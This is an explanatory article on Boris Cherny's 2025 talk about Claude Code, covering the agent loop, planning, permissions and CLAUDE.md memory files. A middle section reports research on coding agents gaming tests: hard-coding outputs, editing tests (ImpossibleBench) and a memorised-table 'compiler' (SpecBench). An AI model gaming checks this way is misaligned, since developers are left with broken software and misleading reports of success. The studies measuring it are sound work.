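# Boris Cherny's talk "Mastering Claude Code in 30 minutes" (Code with Claude, May 2025)

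## The talk, the conference and what Anthropic announced

*Mastering Claude Code in 30 minutes* is a talk that the software engineer Boris Cherny gave on 22 May 2025 in San Francisco, at Code with Claude, the first developer conference of the AI company Anthropic. It covers Claude Code, which Cherny created. The program lets Anthropic's language model, Claude, read and change a developer's files and run commands on the developer's machine. Cherny's title at the time was member of technical staff, as was that of several other Anthropic speakers.

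Cherny began with a show of hands to see who had used Claude Code and invited the rest to install it while he talked. He promised practical tips and said he would mostly skip the history and theory. Newcomers could find it hard to know what to ask for, because Claude Code opens with little more than a line to type on and Anthropic had chosen not to steer users towards any one way of working.

Cherny recommended starting by asking Claude questions about existing code, without changing anything. The next step is to let Claude edit, preferably after it has proposed a plan, and to give it some way to check its own work. Users then connect the tools their team already uses and write down what anyone working on the project needs to know, mainly in a text file named CLAUDE.md. Running Claude Code from scripts and running several copies at once come last.

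Anthropic (2025) scheduled the talk for 4:00 to 4:30 pm, after the morning keynote in which the company made its announcements. Another session, "Claude Code best practices", ran at the same time. Cherny's colleague Sid Bidasaria was due to start "Building headless automation with Claude Code" at 4:30 ("headless" means running without a person at the keyboard). Cherny referred his audience to that session for the details of scripting, which partly explains why he covers it so briefly.

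Speech-recognition software produced the public transcripts of the talk, and they contain errors. "Claude Code" appears as "QuadCode", CLAUDE.md as "Cloud.MD", and Cherny's assurance that a user's code "stays local" as "stays vocal". Most of these errors are harmless, but a reader who copied the folder name ".quad" from the transcript would have the wrong name, because Cherny said ".claude". The first audience question is missing, so his answer about the dangers of terminal commands lacks context. Quotations are worth checking against the recording where possible.

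### How the tool began

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, after five years as a principal engineer at Meta. He described what followed in a 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He joined the Labs team, a tiny group that built experimental products, and wanted to learn Anthropic's API (application programming interface), which other programs use to send requests to Claude. So he built the easiest thing he could think of, a small program that ran in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. He didn't have to design a user interface, and the program took a couple of days to build. "No one asked me to build this CLI" (command-line interface), he said in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*.

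Anthropic published its own history of the tool, "The Making of Claude Code", in July 2026. A long Chinese retelling, 凤凰网's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), describes an internal predecessor called clide. It was slow, and users had to type a string of commands to start it. Cherny had written a code change by hand when a colleague told him he should have used clide. He pasted in the description of the problem, and clide produced the whole change, some five to ten lines, which he had never seen a tool do.

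His own prototype did not start out as a coding product either. In its first demonstration, he asked it what music he was listening to. Accounts differ on how it found out. In the Platformer interview, the model wrote a short script to open his music player, while in the Chinese retelling it took a screenshot of Apple Music and read the title from it. Cherny says there were a couple of versions of the demo, which may explain the difference. He posted the demo on the company's internal chat and got two or three likes. The next day, he found a colleague, Robert Boyce, at the office writing code with the prototype.

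Claude Code spread quickly inside Anthropic. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from around the time of the talk, Cherny said the prototype became useful to him every day once he gave it access to the terminal and the ability to write code. Casey Newton, who interviewed him for Platformer, writes that 20 percent of Anthropic's engineers began using the first internal release on its first day. Cherny himself said it spread over a few weeks, beginning with the people who sat around him. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), he recalled that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it. At the talk, Cherny estimated that about 80 percent of the technical staff used it daily. That is an insider's estimate, and Anthropic's staff paid nothing for a tool that cost outside users about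 $6 a day on average, so the figure is better evidence of enthusiasm within the company than of value for money.

Anthropic approved the Claude Code project in December 2024. A team of six or seven people finished it in a two-week sprint, and the company released it as a research preview in February 2025. Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, decided within five minutes that it would change everything and went around his colleagues' desks getting them to install it, but Tristan Hume, who does performance engineering at Anthropic, found it too weak for his work. According to Anthropic, the disagreement was settled by the next generation of models, Claude 4, which came out on the morning of Cherny's talk.

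An audience member asked Cherny why he had built a terminal program and not an IDE (integrated development environment), a code editor such as VS Code with built-in programming tools. He answered that Anthropic's engineers use many different editors and the terminal was the one thing they had in common. He also suspected that editors might not matter for much longer.

### What happens after the user types a request

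Claude Code is an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads their results until it judges the task done. A model on its own can only produce text, so Claude Code gives it tools. In the talk, Cherny described a small set of them, for editing files, searching files and running bash commands. A bash command is an instruction typed into the terminal, and it can read, change or delete anything the user has access to.

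Anthropic describes the loop in its documentation. Claude Code sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with text, one or more tool requests, or both. If it requests a tool, Claude Code runs it and adds the output to the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. The model then replies again based on everything now in the window. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

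The documentation illustrates this process with a small bug fix. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file.

1. The model requests a bash command, npm test, which runs the project's automatic tests. Three of them fail, and the error messages enter the context window.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests. Both enter the window.
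3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a short message to say that it has fixed the bug, and requests nothing more. The loop stops.

The developer never said which command runs the tests or where the tests were. The model chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. If the edit had been wrong, the second test run would have produced a new error message and the model would have tried again. Larger jobs, such as reorganising a whole module, can take dozens of tool calls. All of this material stays in the context window between turns, and one big file or one command with long output can take up thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

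In May 2025, Claude Code normally stopped for the user's approval before making an edit or running a command that might alter the system. The user could also interrupt it at any point during a task by pressing the escape key.

Cherny contrasted this with earlier coding assistants, most of which completed a line or a few lines at a time. As the developer types, the model guesses how the line continues, and the developer accepts or ignores the guess. These tools don't run the code, so the model gets no feedback on whether its guess works. According to Anthropic's documentation, such inline assistants also see only the current file, while Claude Code can search the whole project. Programmers usually keep a project's files and their recorded history in a repository, most often managed with the version control program git. When a change is ready, they submit it as a pull request, a proposed set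 of edits for others to review before it joins the project. An agent can take on the job from the description of the bug to the pull request, whereas a completion tool helps with the typing along the way.

Cherny called Claude Code "a new kind of AI assistant", which is a fairer description of agents in general than of this one product. Latent Space's hosts, introducing their interview with him, already divided the market into four groups, including autonomous "teammate" agents such as Devin and other terminal agents such as Aider and OpenAI's Codex. Cherny told them the main difference was that Claude Code was rawer, with very little between the user and the model.

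### What Anthropic announced that day

The developer and blogger Simon Willison took live notes at the keynote. His *Live blog* (2025) puts Amodei's announcement of the new models at 9:33 a.m. The models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which is less capable but faster and cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 4 cost $3 and $15, the same as the models they replaced.

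On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix so that tests pass, Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. That is a difference of one problem, so Sonnet 4, the cheaper model, did as well as Opus 4 on this measure. Anthropic gave the models only two tools, one for running bash commands and one for editing files, which is similar to a minimal version of Claude Code. It also reported higher scores, 79.4% for Opus 4 and 80.2% for Sonnet 4, from a method that used more computation. For each problem, it sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the existing tests available to the model, and used a separate scoring model to select one of the rest.

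Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) that OpenAI had declared that the benchmark behind these scores had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Anthropic also said that both new models were 65% less likely than their predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, to use shortcuts or loopholes to finish tasks that invite cheating. This matters for anyone who leaves an agent to work alone. The figure is relative, and the announcement doesn't include the rate at which the new models still cheated.

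Claude Code itself left its preview and became generally available, with the new models inside, and four additions came with it:

- An extension for VS Code, in beta, let developers see Claude's proposed edits inside their own files in the editor.
- A second beta extension did the same for the JetBrains family of editors.
- The Claude Code SDK (software development kit) let developers build the same agent into their own programs and scripts. Anthropic has since renamed it the Agent SDK.
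- A GitHub app, also in beta, let developers mention Claude on a pull request on GitHub, the site where many teams keep their repositories, and have it answer reviewers, repair errors or change the code.

On stage, Anthropic set Claude Code to work on a request that had been open since 2022 in Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program. The agent ran for 90 minutes. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not submitted the result to the Excalidraw project, and that the pull request in the demonstration belonged to a private repository. The audience could not tell whether Excalidraw's maintainers would have wanted the code.

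The remaining announcements were for developers who build their own agents on the API. The code execution tool let Claude run Python in a sealed-off environment on Anthropic's servers, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The MCP connector let developers link Claude to outside services without writing the connecting software. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, and it came out of the same Labs team as Claude Code. The Files API let developers upload a document and then refer to it in requests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic advances with Claude 4, APIs, MCP highlight a move upstack* described an agent that might combine these tools by looking up tasks in the project-management program Asana through the connector, loading the relevant reports through the Files API and analysing them.

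The last of the four, longer prompt caching, is useful because every turn of the loop sends the model the whole conversation, most of which has not changed since the turn before. Caching lets the developer reuse the processed version of the unchanged part, which is cheaper and faster. Until that day the cache had lasted five minutes, so if an agent waited ten minutes for a slow test or a human reply, the whole conversation had to be processed again. The new option kept the cache for an hour, at a higher price.

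Some of these features stayed in beta for a long time. Anthropic did not announce that the Files API was generally available until August 2026, in *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API*. Code execution was already generally available by then.

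## Asking questions first, then planning, editing and checking

Cherny's first rule is to begin by asking Claude Code questions about the code. Anthropic trains its own technical hires this way. On their first day, they install Claude Code and start asking it about the company's code. Cherny thought this also teaches people how to word a request and gives them a sense of what Claude can do in one attempt and where it needs help.

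### Why a function has 15 arguments

In one of his examples, a programmer asks Claude why a function has 15 arguments and why they have such strange names. An argument is a value that a program passes to a function. A function with 15 of them has usually grown over several years, and the reasons are in the project's history rather than in the code. Git records each change as a commit, with an author, a date and a short message. The message often links to an issue, the page where someone reported a bug or asked for a feature. Claude finds the commits that introduced the arguments, checks who made them, reads the linked issues and summarises what happened. A developer could do the same by hand, but it is tedious, and many would ask a colleague instead.

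Cherny said that Claude Code's built-in instructions don't include searching git history, but that the model knows how to use git anyway. Mentioning the history in a prompt still helps. *Claude Code: Best practices for agentic coding*, a longer written guide that Anthropic published a month before the talk, lists "why does ExecutionFactory have such a weird api?" as a poor prompt. It recommends asking Claude to look through ExecutionFactory's git history and summarise how its API came to be. The answer also depends on what people wrote down at the time. If every commit message reads "fix", the model has little evidence and may offer a plausible guess, so it is worth asking which commits the explanation is based on.

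Cherny also asked Claude every Monday what he had shipped that week, and pasted the answer into a document for the team meeting.

Anthropic's staff often ask Claude questions about code. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Of these, 42% used Claude every day to understand code. Only debugging was a more common daily use, at 55%.

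### Search on demand, and whether the code stays local

Claude Code can answer such questions as soon as the user installs it, because it doesn't build an index first. Many coding tools build one by splitting the repository into pieces and converting each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks something, the tool converts the question in the same way and gives the model the pieces whose numbers are closest. In Claude Code, the model instead searches the files for a word, reads what it finds, and searches again with a better word if it needs to.

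Very early versions of Claude Code used an index, Cherny told Latent Space. He said that search on demand beat it "by a lot". When the hosts asked which benchmark showed this, he said it was mostly "vibes", with some internal benchmarks. His other reasons are easier to check. An index goes out of date whenever someone changes the code, and it has to be stored somewhere, which gives attackers another target. However, searching on demand takes longer and uses more tokens.

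After saying in the talk that Claude Code has no index, Cherny assured the audience that Anthropic doesn't upload the code anywhere and that it stays local. This is true of the repository as a whole, since no remote database has a copy of it. But the model doesn't run on the developer's machine, so Claude Code has to send everything in the context window to the model provider. According to Anthropic's official guide, that includes every file Claude reads. If one of those files contains a password, the password is sent too. The lack of an index is therefore not enough for a company that forbids any of its code to leave its network.

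He also said that Anthropic does not train generative models on the code. That no longer holds for every account. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of sessions from accounts that had "opted in to data use for training and analysis". The terms and privacy settings may differ between a personal subscription and a company contract, so anyone who needs this assurance would need to check those for their own type of account.

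### A plan before any code

Once users are comfortable asking questions, they can let Claude edit code. Cherny had seen people start by asking for a 3,000-line feature. Sometimes this worked, and sometimes Claude built something that was not at all what they wanted. He recommended asking for ideas and a plan first, and telling Claude to get approval before writing code. He said users don't need a special mode for this and can simply write "before you write code, make a plan".

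Planning first is useful mostly because it saves time. A user can read a plan in a minute or two and correct a wrong assumption in a sentence, whereas finding the same assumption in 3,000 lines of code may take an afternoon. Anthropic's written guide adds a step before the plan, where Claude reads the relevant files without writing anything. It also suggests saving a good plan in a document or a GitHub issue, so the user can return to it if the code turns out badly.

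Users seem to read the plans. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the company's analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. A model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate.

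By August 2026, Anthropic was advising users to skip planning when fixing a typo, renaming a variable, or making any other change they could describe in one sentence. Planning is most useful when the change affects several files or the user doesn't know the code well.

### Giving Claude a way to check its work

Cherny next advised giving Claude a way to see its own results. In his example, a developer gives Claude a picture of a web page design and asks it to build the page. The first version will be pretty good. If Claude can also take screenshots of the page, for instance with the browser-control program Puppeteer, it can compare them with the picture and correct the differences. After two or three rounds, the page is often almost perfect. For code without a visible result, Claude can use unit tests instead, which are short programs that each run one piece of the code and check that the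 output is right.

Anthropic's April 2025 guide describes a test-first workflow called test-driven development. Suppose a developer wants a function that checks whether a number is prime.

1. The developer asks Claude to write tests from pairs of inputs and expected outputs, such as 7 (prime) and 8 (not prime). The developer also says that this is test-driven development, so that Claude doesn't write a mock, a dummy version of the missing function.
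2. Claude runs the tests to confirm that they fail. If a test passes before the function exists, it isn't testing the function. Claude writes none of the function yet.
3. When the developer is happy with the tests, Claude commits them. Git now has a copy, and any later change to them will be visible.
4. Claude writes the function, with instructions not to modify the tests, and keeps running and correcting it until they all pass. This usually takes a few rounds.
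5. The developer looks over the result, and Claude commits it.

### When the agent satisfies only the test

But a function that returns "prime" for 7 and "not prime" for every other number would pass both tests and still be useless. Cherny told Latent Space about running into this problem when he asked the model to get a test to pass and found, five minutes later, that it had hard-coded everything.

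The April guide's safeguards against this include committing the tests early and forbidding changes to them. It also suggests that at step 4 the developer have independent subagents (further copies of Claude with their own context windows) check that the code isn't just fitted to the tests. Another option is to have one Claude write the tests and a second write the code. The models also improved. Anthropic announced a 65% drop in this kind of shortcut for Claude 4.

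Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the behaviour with tests that no honest solution can pass. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, for example by requiring that 7 not be prime. They told the models to follow the description, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of small programming puzzles. The newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, which fits Anthropic's claim, but Claude Opus 4.1 still cheated on half of another set from the same software projects, in which the tests contradicted one another.

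Their results also help show which safeguards work. Every prompt they compared forbade changing the tests, yet under the loosest one GPT-5 still cheated on 92% of one set of puzzles. A stricter prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, cut the rate to 1%. On the real software projects, stricter wording only cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, so making the test files read-only was particularly effective with Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues also gave models a way to flag a task for a human and stop, which cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but helped far less with Opus 4.1.

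Cherny recommended repeated attempts, which made cheating slightly more common in ImpossibleBench. When the models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, they solved 83% of the ordinary tasks, up from 80%, and cheated on 38% of the impossible ones, up from 33%. Most tasks in normal work have an honest solution, so the trade seems reasonable there, and the ImpossibleBench rates are not an estimate of how often agents cheat from day to day.

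*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, is closer to normal work. It gave agents 30 large programming jobs, all of them possible, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that combined the features as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might check grouping, while a hidden one would join two tables, group the result and filter it. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on the visible ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models and tended to be larger for bigger programs. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

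Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which probably goes too far. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself proof of gaming. Some of these failures may be ordinary bugs. Either way, the developer has broken software. A sensible precaution is to write some tests that use several features together and keep the agent from accessing a few of them. Cherny's advice holds up, but a passing test suite is weaker evidence that the code works when the agent has spent an hour trying to make it pass.

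### Approving, interrupting and the danger of bash

In May 2025, users who found it slow to approve every edit could press Shift+Tab to accept edits automatically, but bash commands still needed approval. Cherny did this when he could see that Claude was on the right track, or when it was writing unit tests and running them until they passed.

A bash command can delete the whole disk, while a bad edit is usually easy to undo. Cherny told Latent Space that the main danger with edits is that the model goes the wrong way and nobody notices for ten minutes.

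Pressing Escape interrupts Claude without damaging the session. Cherny gave the example of a proposed 20-line edit in which 19 lines are perfect. He presses Escape, says what is wrong with the remaining line and has Claude redo the edit. Pressing Escape twice goes back to an earlier point in the conversation.

During questions, Cherny described the work of making bash commands safe as especially tricky. Bash is "inherently pretty dangerous", he said, but an engineer who has to approve every command can't get anything done. Running everything inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the same machine, would limit the damage, but not everyone works that way. Anthropic's answer had three parts:

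- Some commands only read, such as the one that lists the files in a folder, and Claude Code treats these as safe.
- Static analysis, which means examining a command without running it, determines which commands Claude can safely combine. This matters because one line of bash can hold several commands, and a harmless first one may have a destructive one behind it.
- Users and organisations can keep lists of allowed and blocked commands at several levels, so that a developer can approve the project's test command once and for all.

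The trade-off he described still exists. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands, but it is hard to believe that people read each one carefully, especially since the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic has since replaced much of this manual approval with an automated check, which is now the default on most subscription plans.

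Experienced users had already been moving in that direction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% by about 750 sessions. Some of that increase may come from people getting round to changing the default settings. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, probably because someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets Claude run has to watch and step in when it goes wrong.

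### Faster onboarding, daily use and productivity

Cherny estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's technical staff used Claude Code every day. He also said that onboarding new technical hires used to take two or three weeks and now took two or three days. He didn't explain how anyone had measured either figure.

The onboarding figure is harder to assess because Cherny didn't say what a new hire must be able to do before onboarding counts as finished. A few days is believable for getting the tools running and making a first change, but much less so for learning the system well enough to review other people's changes. The April guide says only that asking Claude questions had significantly improved "ramp-up time".

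Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff is more detailed, though it didn't measure onboarding either. It combined a survey with interviews of 53 people and an analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Anthropic also reported that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code.

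These employees were answering their company's questions about its own product, and not anonymously. About half volunteered through posts on the company's internal chat, so keen users were probably over-represented. The survey therefore can't confirm the 80% figure, though it doesn't make the figure implausible. The count of pull requests is more reliable, but staff also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including small fixes and nice-to-have dashboards. A pull request for such work has some value, but probably less than the average earlier one.

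People's sense of their own productivity can be misleading. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that was under way when Cherny spoke. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most who used it worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

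That result does not refute Cherny's onboarding claim. METR's developers knew their code thoroughly so, unlike new hires, they had little to gain from asking questions about it. The trial does undermine the 50% that Anthropic's staff reported, and any other figure based on people's own impressions.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to its February 2026 update, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it,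 and AI probably helps most with those tasks. METR thinks that developers were faster with AI by early 2026, but that the size of the effect is unknown and probably larger than it measured.

Later figures suggest that productivity has risen, but they aren't conclusive. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Anthropic has said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this means each researcher gets at least twice as much done, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

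Gains for one developer can also create problems for the team. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains did.

### Whether quick answers get in the way of learning

If new hires get their answers from Claude, they may finish onboarding sooner but understand less. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed were worried about this. One said that someone who debugs a hard problem alone learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. A senior engineer said that junior engineers now asked their senior colleagues fewer questions, but got better answers and learned faster.

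Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't settle this. Usage records show what people do with AI, but not what they could do without it. Controlled experiments test that, but on narrow groups, and the results vary a good deal with how people use the AI. Fan proposes randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback, then testing people without the AI. An employer could run a similar experiment on its new hires.

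Knowing the task also helps people use Claude Code. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Most of the benefit came from getting past the novice stage, which is the purpose of onboarding. So Cherny's rule is probably most useful when new hires ask Claude how the code works, and least useful when they ask Claude to do the work and never look at how it was done.

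## Memory files and the management of context

Claude can learn a lot by searching the code and its history, but engineers also know much about their systems and how they came to be that isn't recorded in either. In his talk at Anthropic's conference, Cherny's next step was to write this knowledge down. He said that the more of this context Claude gets, the smarter its decisions will be.

The main place for this knowledge is CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session. But Cherny advised keeping it as short as possible, because a long one uses up context and usually isn't very useful. The one in Claude Code's own repository covered common bash commands, a style guide and a few core files.

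The two pieces of advice are consistent if "more context" means more of what the current task needs. Loading the right text at the right time then matters a lot, and Claude Code had so many ways to do this that Cherny struggled to fit them on one slide.

### Ways into the context window

The locations below come from Anthropic's current documentation. The sign ~ stands for the user's home folder.

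| Route | Location | When the text enters the context window |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation file | A system folder that administrators control, such as /etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md on Linux | At the start of every session, before the other files |
| User file | ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md | At the start of every session, in all of that user's projects |
| Project file | CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder, which the team shares through git | At the start of every session in the project |
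| Personal project file | CLAUDE.local.md in the same folder, which the user keeps out of git | Straight after the project file |
| Nested file | CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | When Claude first reads or edits another file in that subfolder |
| Slash command | A saved prompt under .claude, in the project or the home folder | When the user types a slash and the command's name |
| File mention | Any file or folder | When the user types @ and its name |

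Slash commands suit instructions that people need only now and then. The Claude Code team had an automated job that used one to label GitHub issues. Users could also run a bash command by typing an exclamation mark before it, which added the command and its output to the context window.

In May 2025, Claude Code also had a shortcut for adding to the memory files. If Claude kept using a tool wrongly, the user typed # and the correction, then chose a file, and Claude Code wrote the note into it. The /memory command showed, and still shows, which files are in use.

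Claude Code joins the memory files in order from broadest to most specific. A later file doesn't override an earlier one. If the user's file specifies tabs and the project's file specifies spaces, Claude receives both instructions and may follow either.

Other coding agents use a file called AGENTS.md for the same purpose, and more than 60,000 repositories have one. Claude Code now reads it too, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A personal CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from reading the team's instructions, probably without noticing.

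### A repository with two subfolders

Suppose a repository called shop has two subfolders, web and server, with a CLAUDE.md at the top and another in each subfolder. A developer who also has a user file and a CLAUDE.local.md starts Claude Code in shop and asks it to fix the checkout button.

1. Claude Code loads the user file, shop/CLAUDE.md and shop/CLAUDE.local.md, in that order. Neither subfolder's file is in the context window yet.
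2. Claude searches for the button and opens web/checkout.ts. Claude Code now adds web/CLAUDE.md, which explains how to run the browser tests.
3. Claude fixes the button and runs those tests. It hasn't opened anything in server, so server/CLAUDE.md has taken up no space.
4. A test fails because the server returns the wrong price. Claude opens server/prices.ts, and Claude Code loads server/CLAUDE.md.

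If the developer had started in shop/server, Claude Code would have loaded that folder's file and the one above it straight away. When a file loads also affects where a rule should go. A rule such as "Put new payment code in server, not in web" belongs in the top file, because Claude has to choose between the two folders before it opens anything in either.

In a long session, the command /compact frees up space by replacing the conversation so far with a summary. Claude Code then rereads the top CLAUDE.md from disk, but it reloads a nested file only when Claude next works in that file's folder. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost, so anything that has to last is better written down.

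### Advice to the model and rules in the program

The contents of a memory file are advice that the model receives as text. The model usually follows this advice, but Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance. Settings differ because Claude Code itself applies them, whatever the model does.

Cherny's example was a web address that nobody in a company should fetch. If the company writes this rule in CLAUDE.md, Claude will probably follow it, but it might overlook the rule or give more weight to a conflicting request from the user. If an administrator puts the address in the organisation's policy file, Claude Code refuses the fetch and the employee can't override it. The same file can approve commands for everyone. Claude Code now also has hooks, commands that the program runs automatically, for actions that must happen at a fixed point, such as running a formatter after each edit.

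How much the difference matters depends on how often agents ignore the advice. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues measured this in real projects in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026). They took instructions from context files (files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md), had a model write a small script to check each one, and ran the scripts on code that agents had committed. The agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions in every commit where the instruction applied, and never followed 37.3% of them. On average, Claude Code complied with an instruction 52.2% of the time, compared with 66.0% for GitHub's Copilot.

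These percentages are rough. Half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and when Voria and colleagues checked a sample of the scripts by hand, only 71% tested the instruction properly. They also couldn't include instructions like "run the linter", which leave no trace in the finished files. Still, even a much lower failure rate would be too high for a rule about passwords or customer data. Teams should put such rules in settings or hooks where they can, and use CLAUDE.md for matters of judgement that a program can't easily enforce, like which of two coding styles to prefer.

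### Start with what the whole team can use

Cherny called his chart of all these options "kind of an insane matrix". For anyone unsure where to begin, he recommended shared project files, because one person does a little work and everyone on the team benefits.

Cherny's example was the repository that holds Anthropic's web and app code. Someone had added a .mcp.json file listing an MCP server (a program that offers tools to the model) for controlling a browser with Puppeteer. When engineers run Claude Code in that repository, they get a prompt to install the server. Claude can then test the app and check its own screenshots, without each engineer having to find and configure the tool.

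Sharing a CLAUDE.md file also spreads its mistakes. If someone renames the test command and forgets to update the file, every colleague's session starts with the wrong command. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites the term "context rot" for such stale instructions. It makes sense to review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code. Anthropic has added a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that looks for contradictions and references to files that no longer exist.

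### What happens as the window fills

The talk says little about managing a long session, which Anthropic's written guide of April 2025 covers in more detail. As Claude works, its context window fills with old files, command output and abandoned ideas, and this can reduce performance well before the window is full. For example, the model can still draw on a wrong theory from an hour earlier.

The guide recommends typing /clear between tasks to empty the conversation, and giving investigations to subagents. To find out where an app checks passwords, for example, a subagent might read 30 files in its own context window and send back a one-paragraph summary. This leaves more of the main agent's context window for changing the code. But the main agent hasn't read the files, so it may not notice if the summary is wrong.

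McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured one way in which sessions deteriorate. CLAUDE.md told Claude to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", an instruction that is easy to follow and to check. Over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds of compliance fell by an average of about 5.6% with each further function in a session. So if the odds were 9 to 1 for one function, they would be about 8.5 to 1 for the next. The decline was uneven, however. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and had not set out to test for it. The experiment also can't show whether a fuller context window caused it.

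### Do context files help?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether agents solve more problems with these files. They used 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks from popular Python projects without context files, and built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without a file and with a model-generated file. They also attempted the second set with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed.

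Neither kind of file made a significant difference compared with having none. Generated files lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about 4 percentage points (62% against 58%), which Gloaguen and colleagues report as a relative difference of 7%. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, was the only agent that did slightly worse with the developers' files than with none.

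Generated files also raised the cost per task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files are too short for their length to be the cause. The developers' files averaged 641 words, or about 850 tokens at roughly four tokens for every three words. That is 0.4% of a 200,000-token window, and even at two tokens per word it would be well under 1%. Claude Code sends the file again on every turn, though caching makes the repeats cheaper. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and the cost of a task.

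Most of the extra cost came from what the agents did after reading the files. They ran more tests, searched more and opened more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the second set fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success.

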